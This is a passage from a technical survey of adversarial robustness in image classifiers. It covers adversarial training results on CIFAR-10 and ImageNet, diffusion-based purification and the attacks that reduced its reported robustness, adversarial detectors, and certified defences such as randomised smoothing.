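Replacing the ten PGD steps with a single FGSM step greatly reduces the computation needed for training. A ResNet-18 trained this way, with each FGSM step taken from a random starting point, had 43.21% robust accuracy on the 2020 leaderboard, close to that of Madry and colleagues' much larger network. But one-step training can fail suddenly, with accuracy against PGD dropping to about zero within an epoch (one pass through the training data) while accuracy against FGSM stays high or even rises.

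The network has learned to defeat FGSM, the attack it trains on. FGSM always moves the input the full distance ε, so the network can lower its loss at that one point and leave it high at shorter distances, where PGD finds it. The training thus creates a form of gradient masking.

Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), examines one such failure, which occurred in the ninth epoch at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Lin traced it to abnormal adversarial examples, one-step perturbations that fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, and their number climbs as robust accuracy collapses. Penalising these examples during training prevented the collapse. Lin also found that the failed networks depend on shortcuts in particular layers, which give correct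 answers against the one-step attack without real robustness, and that perturbing the weights layer by layer disrupts these shortcuts.

N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues (2022), is simpler. It starts from stronger noise and does not clip the result:

δ = η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)), with each entry of η drawn uniformly from −2ε to 2ε.

At ε = 8/255, a pixel value can move by up to 24/255 during training, and the end point of the single step is unpredictable. Adding the extra noise takes almost no computation. Whichever remedy they use, developers who rely on one-step training should run a short PGD attack on held-out images every epoch, because accuracy against FGSM doesn't show whether the model has lost its robustness to stronger attacks.

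### From 44% to 71% on CIFAR-10

By 2020, better training methods had raised robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 from 44.04% to 56.17% on the same architecture, with weight perturbation producing the later figure. More data then had a larger effect. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues showed that training a wide network on extra photographs raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

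Suitable extra photographs are hard to find, so researchers began to generate images with diffusion models. These images help even when the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, because they fill in the space between the originals, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise a robust answer for each one. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a WideResNet-28-10 had 63.35% robust accuracy with one million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million. The second training run was also six times as long, but doubling the length of the first had added only 0.6 points, so most of the gain probably came from the data.

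In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million synthetic images and reached 70.69% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Peng and colleagues changed the network's architecture and reached 71.07% the same year.

| Model | Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
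| Weight perturbation, 2020 | None | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

### Scaling laws and the 90% plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could take this. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images each, using generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, one of them reduces to

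loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. More weights shrink the first term and more images the second, but nothing removes E. Poorer synthetic images raise E and reduce the benefit of adding more of them.

With good synthetic data, the best way to use more computation is to increase the number of weights and the number of training images at about the same rate. A hundred times as much computation should go towards about nine times as many weights and eleven times as many images. By this standard, Zekai Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, and one trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7%.

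The largest run trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and the CIFAR-10 training set, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It took over 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOPs) and produced the 73.71% result in the table.

The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The exact figures are unreliable because they extend the fitted curves to a billion times the computation of the largest run. The prediction of diminishing returns is more reliable, because gains were already slow within the measured range. A better architecture or training method could change the curve.

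#### What people see in the perturbed images

The plateau could result from a flaw in the formulas, so Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether people could do better. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then labelled the clean versions. Assuming people would label all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set was 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4's was 85.31%.

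An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the image clearly showed an object of another class. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the average human accuracy to 96.46%.

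Average human accuracy on the 2,629 images fell from about 89% before the attack to about 64% after it, so about 300 of the roughly 950 errors would have occurred without it. The three participants were members of the research team, a small and unrepresentative group, and the attack targeted the model rather than them. The study is good evidence that some images at 8/255 no longer match their label, but weak evidence for a human limit of exactly 90%.

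It also affects what we can expect training to achieve. If the inner maximisation sometimes turns a horse into a plausible deer, the image keeps its "horse" label, and the training step teaches the model to call a deer a horse. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that this happens.

### The highest figure now

The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in July 2026 had 75.28% robust accuracy, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust and standard models. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an addition by Amini and colleagues called MeanSparse, which needs no further training. Before each activation function, it replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself:

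a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and otherwise stays the same,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set. If μ is 0.4, σ is 0.8 and α is 0.25, every value between 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.4. Small perturbations in that range no longer reach the next layer. They also have no gradient, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the method masks gradients.

They report that it also helps against black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack lowers its robust accuracy only slightly. But its lead over the original network is only 157 of 10,000 test images, so a little masking could account for much of it. Results from other additions also give reason for caution. When Gonçalves and colleagues added a module that rescales a ResNet-18's activations, the network's accuracy rose by 9.5 points against 100-step PGD but by only 3.0 against AutoAttack.

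The safer figure is therefore 73.71%, from a network with no known masking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks this network first on RobustBench, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) calls it the empirical state of the art. Habibi and colleagues claimed a higher figure in September, but a transferred attack reduced their model's accuracy to below 73.71%.

### ImageNet, transformers and larger datasets

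Vision transformers also benefit from adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that a vision transformer with 2-pixel patches reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with 50 million synthetic images. Peng and colleagues' convolutional network, trained with the same number, had about a point less clean accuracy and almost the same robust accuracy.

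On ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. Amini and colleagues used MeanSparse to raise the robust accuracy of Swin-L, a large transformer with 78.92% clean accuracy, from 59.56% to 62.12%. The result was still the top ImageNet entry in Bunzel's comparison, but the same doubt about masking applies. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

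All but one of these 30 models learned from ImageNet alone. In the 2024 AdvXL project, Zeyu Wang and colleagues trained much larger transformers on images collected from the web and reported higher robust accuracy than 62.12%, the best result on RobustBench's list. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks and finished with larger images and stronger attacks.

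#### Robust CLIP encoders

Adversarial training can also protect an encoder that other systems build on. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector φ(x) with vectors for captions such as "a photo of a cat". TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues (2022), continues training the image encoder on perturbed ImageNet pictures and uses these comparisons as the class scores:

minimise E[ max L(s(x + δ), y) ], where sᵢ(x) is the cosine similarity of φ(x) and caption i.

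Because this rewards the encoder only for separating the classes in the training data, it can lose information that other tasks need. FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), needs no labels. It keeps the vector of each perturbed image close to the one that the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean image:

minimise E[ max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ].

The new encoder produces vectors similar to the old one's, so a developer can use it in an existing vision-language model without retraining the language part. Schlarmann and colleagues found that this method preserved more performance on other tasks than TeCoA did.

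Both methods protect only systems that use the retrained encoder, and only near the limit used in training. The public FARE encoders were trained at 2/255 and 4/255, while most of the transfer attacks on commercial assistants described earlier used 16/255. Robust accuracy at the training limit is therefore weak evidence of resistance to those attacks.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points, and the results of the most robust model in each group.

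| Test | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind an ordinary model of the same architecture | Most robust model: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 93.6%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 95.5%, 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 75.1%, 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 78.8%, 62.12% |

The third column includes only exact matches, and the second and third rows have just 9 or 10 of them. Bunzel also gives figures that use related architectures when no exact match exists, but the CIFAR-100 ones look wrong because they compare the most robust CIFAR-100 model with an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, the value used for a related network on CIFAR-10.

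Adversarial training appears to reduce accuracy on clean images by a little or a lot, depending on the ordinary model chosen for comparison. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary WideResNet and 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Someone choosing a model for a product should compare the robust model with the best ordinary model they could use.

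#### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which no amount of training data removes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. One feature matches the label 95% of the time and is too strong for the attacker to reverse. Another 10,000 features are each only weakly related to the label, with a mean of 0.03 in its direction and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging these weak features predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time if an attacker can shift each one by 0.06, which reverses the direction of its mean. A model that uses the strong feature alone has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. They proved that any model with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy.

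This example shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be inherent, but not that it is this large for photographs. The weak features in the example are non-robust in the sense used by Ilyas and colleagues, and real images contain them too. The accuracy a model must lose without them depends on how well the robust features identify the object, and people recognise most objects without relying on faint patterns.

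Results with larger datasets suggest that much of the current loss of accuracy is avoidable. Training on extra photographs raised the clean accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' model by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7. The two could not both have improved if the model had already reached an inherent limit.

Training methods also cause some of the loss. Wang and colleagues studied training images so close to a decision boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255 could change the model's answer. Using smaller perturbations on these images raised clean accuracy and barely affected robust accuracy. Their full method, which also encourages consistent answers on blends of perturbed images, slightly improved a ResNet-18's clean accuracy, from 82.92% to 83.69%, and its robust accuracy, from 46.74% to 47.94%.

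None of this has eliminated the loss of accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at ℓ∞ 8/255, the smallest gap to the best ordinary model was 4.27 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Only two of the 184 models with matched baselines beat their baselines, each by about 0.4 points, and later training recipes have improved on those used for the ImageNet baselines. For a given dataset and architecture, a developer should still expect to lose accuracy, and the loss is likely to be greater with more classes and less data per class.

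### Attack types absent from training

Robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over poorly to others, as Laidlaw and colleagues found when they attacked an ℓ∞-trained classifier with ℓ2 perturbations and slight warps. Talluri tested ten leading ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. That figure needs an independent check because, in the list of models, Talluri attributes Peng and colleagues' 71.07% to a different paper.

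Common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog do less damage than adversarial perturbations because they aren't chosen to cause errors. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on adversarial examples and tested it on 15 types of corruption at five strengths. Under corruption, the model lost 10.4% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.0% on CIFAR-100 and 52.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. Resistance to corruption on a simple dataset is therefore a poor predictor of resistance on a harder one.

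The inner maximisation can use any attack, so a developer who expects warped or tilted images can train on the most damaging of several attack types for each image. Each added type slows training and may further reduce accuracy on the original type. The training also protects only against the kinds of changes it includes, so developers should keep at least one attack type out of training to use as a test.

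## Cleaning, randomising or rejecting inputs

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so it doesn't help a company that bought its model from someone else or can't afford to retrain it. Other defences leave the model unchanged and clean, randomise or reject its inputs. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes purification, the cleaning approach, as a way to remove perturbations without retraining. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues write that a purifier trained without reference to any attack or classifier could protect existing classifiers against unforeseen attacks.

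### Compression, resizing and rounding

The first defences of this kind used ordinary image processing. JPEG compression discards fine detail, random resizing shifts the perturbation from where the attacker planned it, and bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Three bits give eight levels about 36/255 apart, so rounding usually removes a change of 8/255.

About 22% of pixel values lie close enough to a rounding boundary for the perturbation to push them over it, and each of those then moves by the full 36/255. The average change is still 8/255, so in a linear model rounding would leave the perturbation's total effect about the same.

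In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and EOT to reduce the accuracy of two defences of this type to zero. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's success against filters and JPEG compression to how little these defences change the image.

### Diffusion purification step by step

Later purifiers rebuild the image with a generative model. The best-known design is DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, which uses a diffusion model trained only to generate images:

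1. Add noise. Choose a time t* between 0, where the image is intact, and 1, where only noise is left. Then compute x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η, where η is random Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
2. Run the reverse process. The diffusion network estimates how to make the noisy image more natural. The purifier takes a small step in that direction, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches time 0. At t* = 0.1, this takes 100 steps.
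3. Give the result to the unchanged classifier.

With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 41/255. That is five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation, but random noise mostly cancels out across pixels. In a linear model with 3,072 pixel values, a perturbation aligned with the weights would still shift the score about ten times as much as the noise, so the reverse process has to remove much of the perturbation.

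Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. The theorem doesn't establish how close they are at a particular t*.

#### Choosing the noise level

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues derive a limit, which holds with high probability, on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x:

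‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + C₁ · √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ,

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*. At t* = 0 only ‖δ‖₂ remains, because the purifier has done nothing. The other two terms grow with the noise, as the purifier has to invent more of the image.

On CIFAR-10, raising the noise level t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% but raised accuracy under a BPDA attack from 77.43% to 81.40%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested higher noise levels with a stronger attack. Clean accuracy kept falling, while accuracy under attack rose until about t* = 0.2 and then fell too.

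The best noise level also depends on the attack and the image. Warps needed more noise than ℓ∞ perturbations in DiffPure's tests. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets a separate level for each image, using the diffusion model's estimate of how far the image is from a natural one.

Another purifier, GDMP, steers the reverse process towards the input to preserve the object. In Lee and Kim's tests, steering by SSIM, a similarity score, raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but cut robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%, presumably because an output closer to the input keeps more of the perturbation.

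### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, over five points more than the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. Lee and Kim retested DiffPure in 2023, as did Wang, Fu and colleagues in *DiffHammer* (2024). Kassis, Hengartner and Yu developed another attack in *DiffBreak* (2024). *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, reports the result of that attack on a DiffPure variant.

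| Test | Attack | Limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT and direct gradients | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | Selective attack, average over submissions | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 66.62% |
| Wang and colleagues | Selective attack, correct on every submission | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 35.16% |
| *TARO* | Low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* | No norm limit | 0.0% |

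The tests use three different limits, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. Each test exposed a different weakness in earlier evaluations.

#### Inaccurate gradients

A white-box attack on DiffPure needs a gradient through all the denoising steps, and storing every step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. They checked it on a one-dimensional Gaussian example, where its error shrank as the steps got smaller.

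Lee and Kim suspected that numerical errors made the adjoint method unreliable on real networks. They approximated the purifier with fewer, longer denoising steps and backpropagated through those directly. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with direct gradients. AutoAttack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.60% even with direct gradients.

DiffPure's 85.42% accuracy under Square Attack doesn't rule out gradient masking, although Nie and colleagues took it as evidence against masking. Square Attack is a black-box attack, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the white-box gradients are reliable.

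Lee and Kim themselves replied with a purifier that runs eight rounds of noising and denoising, with less noise in the early rounds, and combines the predictions from ten complete runs. It reached 55.82%, well below the 66.01% of an adversarially trained network of the same size under PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 42.15%, against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained model they tested, but the attack there had only 20 iterations instead of 200.

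They also found that purification can weaken a model that is already robust. It lowered one adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defences worked better together, but had tested this with the weaker gradients.

*ADBM* (2024) recommends computing the full gradient with gradient checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, and using many iterations and random draws. It also proposes a purifier based on a modified diffusion process.

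#### Averages that hide weaknesses

Averaging gradients with EOT works well only if one perturbation can defeat most of the random purifications. If half of them are vulnerable in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the gradients cancel and the attack makes no progress.

Wang and colleagues' attack estimates which of the sampled purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. It combines the gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates the result through a single representative purification, which saves most of the computation. The attack came within 10% of its best result after 26 iterations, while PGD took over 100.

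The method of counting successes had a larger effect than the new attack. A random defence can give different answers to the same image, so an attacker can submit it again. At 4/255, ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 69.80%, about three points more than the selective attack did. When the model had to be right on every submission, accuracy under PGD was 41.02%. If each answer has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 60%. Even without an attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 90.98% to 76.56% when every answer had to be correct.

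The stricter measure suits a face login, where an attacker can try several times and needs to succeed only once. The average is more relevant when an attacker gets only one attempt. A defender can limit attempts or take a majority vote over many purifications, but voting isn't reliable. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found that their attack also defeats majority voting, and that earlier tests had used faulty gradients and too few random draws.

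#### Perturbations that look natural to the purifier

Kassis and colleagues argue that a gradient attack manipulates the diffusion model as well as the classifier, so the purifier won't reliably return a natural version of the original. Their low-frequency attack makes broad, smooth changes and uses perceptual measures such as LPIPS to keep them hard to notice. A denoiser has trouble removing these changes because they resemble ordinary image content.

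*TARO* reports that its purifier remains much more robust under this attack, including against adversarial examples transferred from the DiffPure variant. These results are self-reported, and DiffPure's history is a good reason to wait for an outside test before relying on them.

### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

DiffPure's results suggest that its robustness depends heavily on randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with an equivalent deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

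*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests this by letting the attacker know the random choices. It concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly make the right attack direction hard to find and cannot remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches a milder conclusion, that purifiers often weaken a perturbation by smoothing it but rarely restore the model's original response.

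Randomness can still help if the attacker gets one attempt and can't predict the draw, but it also makes robustness harder to measure. The 2024 paper's remedy is to train the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. This may improve its cleaning, but it removes two of the reasons for choosing purification, which were that the purifier needed no retraining and was independent of the attack.

### The cost per image

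On one NVIDIA V100 GPU, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.055 seconds per image. With DiffPure at t* = 0.1, it took 10.56 seconds, about 190 times as long. On ImageNet, DiffPure took 17.14 seconds at the setting Nie and colleagues used in their accuracy tests. A camera at 30 frames per second would record over 300 frames while DiffPure cleaned one CIFAR-10 image, and Nie and colleagues accept that the method is unsuitable for real-time use.

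A service that screens a million images a day, one at a time, would need about 122 such GPUs with DiffPure and one without it. Lee and Kim's stronger version uses 4,700 denoising steps per image instead of 100. At DiffPure's speed per step, that would take about eight minutes per image if the runs were done one after another.

Diffusion purification takes time in proportion to its number of reverse steps, so using fewer would make it faster. In *ADBM*'s tests, cutting DiffPure from 100 reverse steps to ten lowered clean accuracy from 90.49% to 84.77% and robust accuracy from 45.83% to 41.02%. With DDIM, a sampler designed for fewer steps, the same cut lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.2. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) instead trains a faster purifier to imitate the long process. A shorter process is also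 easier to backpropagate through, which saves the attacker time.

### Rejecting suspicious images

A detector checks whether an image looks adversarial, and the system rejects the image if it does. This appears easier than recovering the right label, but it is practical only where rejection is safe. A phone that rejects a face can ask for a PIN instead, but a moving car still needs information about the road after it rejects a camera image.

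In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the detectors they examined. A detector is another function of the image, so an attacker can include it in the loss. If D(x) is the detector's score and it rejects images above a threshold τ, the attacker can solve

minimise max(0, z_y − highest wrong logit) + λ · max(0, D(x + δ) − τ), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The first term pushes the classifier towards an error, and the second keeps the detector from flagging the input. A test that leaves out the second term measures only how well the detector catches attackers who don't know it exists.

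*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes ADNet, a detector that works separately from the classifier, and suggests that this independence makes it resistant to attacks on itself. That may help while the detector stays secret, but an attacker who has a copy can compute its gradients, as with any other network.

#### Tramèr's argument

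Tramèr proved in 2021 that a strong detector implies a strong classifier. Suppose that a system with a detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that resists perturbations up to ε/2 without rejecting anything:

1. Take an attacked image x̃, which lies within ε/2 of the unknown clean image x.
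2. Search every image within ε/2 of x̃ until the detector accepts one.
3. Return the system's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because x is one of the candidates and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̃ and therefore within ε of x. The detector has accepted that image, so its label must be correct.

This gives reviewers a quick plausibility check. A claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detection system at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best trustworthy figure for a practical classifier is 73.71%, so the claim would need exceptional evidence.

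The argument doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. A fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust, because the search covers up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images at ε/2 = 8/255, where each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels. The argument is stronger if the obstacle is a shortage of training data, because the construction needs no extra data.

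Halving the distance also weakens the check for small perturbations, since a detector that works at 8/255 implies only that some classifier works at 4/255. The argument covers detectors that judge each image separately, so doesn't apply to systems that look for runs of similar queries.

### Changing an image before the attacker gets it

The owner of an image can sometimes alter it before an attack to make later perturbations less effective, which is called preemptive robustification. Liang and Pun describe two earlier methods, from 2022 and 2023, that compute the protective change using a suitable classifier and either a slow search or a specially trained generator.

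Liang and Pun's own method only sharpens the image:

x′ = Clip(x + α · (K ∗ x)),

where K multiplies each pixel value by eight and subtracts its eight neighbours. For a value of 0.60 whose neighbours average 0.58, the result is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. With α = 0.1, the method raises the value by 0.016, or about 4/255. This counteracts the tendency of transferable perturbations to reduce fine detail, and it is fast enough for an ordinary processor.

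Sharpening lowered the success rate of untargeted transfer attacks by an average of 12.7 points when the attacker used one substitute model and 14.7 points when the attacker used several. Against adversarially trained models, it lowered the success rate from 12.1% to 10.3%. Clean accuracy changed by 0.2 points at α = 0.1 and 1.5 points at α = 0.25. Sharpening still helped when images were JPEG-compressed before the attack.

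All these tests used transfer attacks, so they don't show whether sharpening helps against an attacker who has the target model's weights or can query the model. Liang and Pun also didn't test an attacker who blurs the image first to undo the sharpening, an obvious adaptive attack because the method is public.

Preemptive defence requires a trustworthy owner who handles the image before the attacker does. A news agency could treat its photographs before publishing them, and a phone could treat a picture before sending it over an insecure connection. Preemptive defence can't protect an upload filter, where the attacker supplies the image, or a car's camera, where the attacker has already altered the scene. If the owner and the recipient can cooperate, a digital signature is a better safeguard against tampering in transit, since it reveals any change to the file. Sharpening is more useful when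 the recipient is unknown or when websites will resize and recompress the image.

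## Proving that no small perturbation can change the answer

Researchers judged the defences described so far by attacking them, and several looked strong until somebody built a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's answer on a given image, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The largest perturbation size that the proof covers is the image's certified radius. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

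Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's true robustness because attacks can miss adversarial examples, while certified accuracy is a lower limit because a proof can fail when its method is too crude. If a model keeps 70% accuracy under attack and has 45% certified accuracy, nobody knows whether the 25% of images that withstood the attack but were not certified have adversarial examples.

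### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to give x + η,

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the majority class with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g keeps its answer under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

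R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that has this value of p. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The shift does most damage if f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with the wrong class on the side that the cloud moves towards. The probability of the original class then falls to

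Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the top class's probability from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, so the class no longer has a majority. Every other classifier with the same p loses less. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond R. The proof doesn't depend on the architecture or weights of f, so it works for networks of any size.

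#### Samples, abstentions and time

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If this limit is above 1/2, return the class and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

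Establishing p = 0.9 takes about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes. Even a unanimous vote establishes only p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ, so ten times the computation raises it by only 19%. More noise also raises the limit but makes the image harder to recognise, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images.

On 2019 hardware, a certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate can be done with fewer copies. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

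An attacker can cause more abstentions without breaking the guarantee. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.63 is within the certified radius but can reduce the majority from 90% to 51%. The true majority class does not change, but 100 copies are too few to tell 51% from a tie, so the system abstains.

### Denoising before the vote

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy, and a method that requires this training can't use models that somebody else has already trained. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier can be treated together as the classifier f.

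Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. For each noisy copy, they find the time t at which the diffusion model's noise level matches the copy's, given by (1 − α)/α = σ². They multiply the copy by √α, remove the noise in a single step, and classify the result. Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure run many steps, but in this method the longer random process tended to add false details that could make the image look like another class.

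One denoising step still leaves errors, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes the denoised images especially hard to classify, then train the classifier on those images.

The tables give certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets. The first covers ImageNet.

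| Source | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |

The second covers CIFAR-10.

| Source | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% (75%) | 43% (75%) | 32% (65%) | 22% (66%) |
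| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 79.3% (91.2%) | 65.5% (91.2%) | 48.7% (87.3%) | 35.5% (81.5%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% (75.2%) | 62.8% (75.2%) | 54.6% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% at radius 0.5 has a margin of error of about nine points, which is too wide to show an improvement. Their gain at radius 3.0 is too large to be chance. On CIFAR-10, they lead at the larger radii, but the earlier work by Carlini and colleagues leads at the smaller ones, partly because it used a vision transformer with additional training data.

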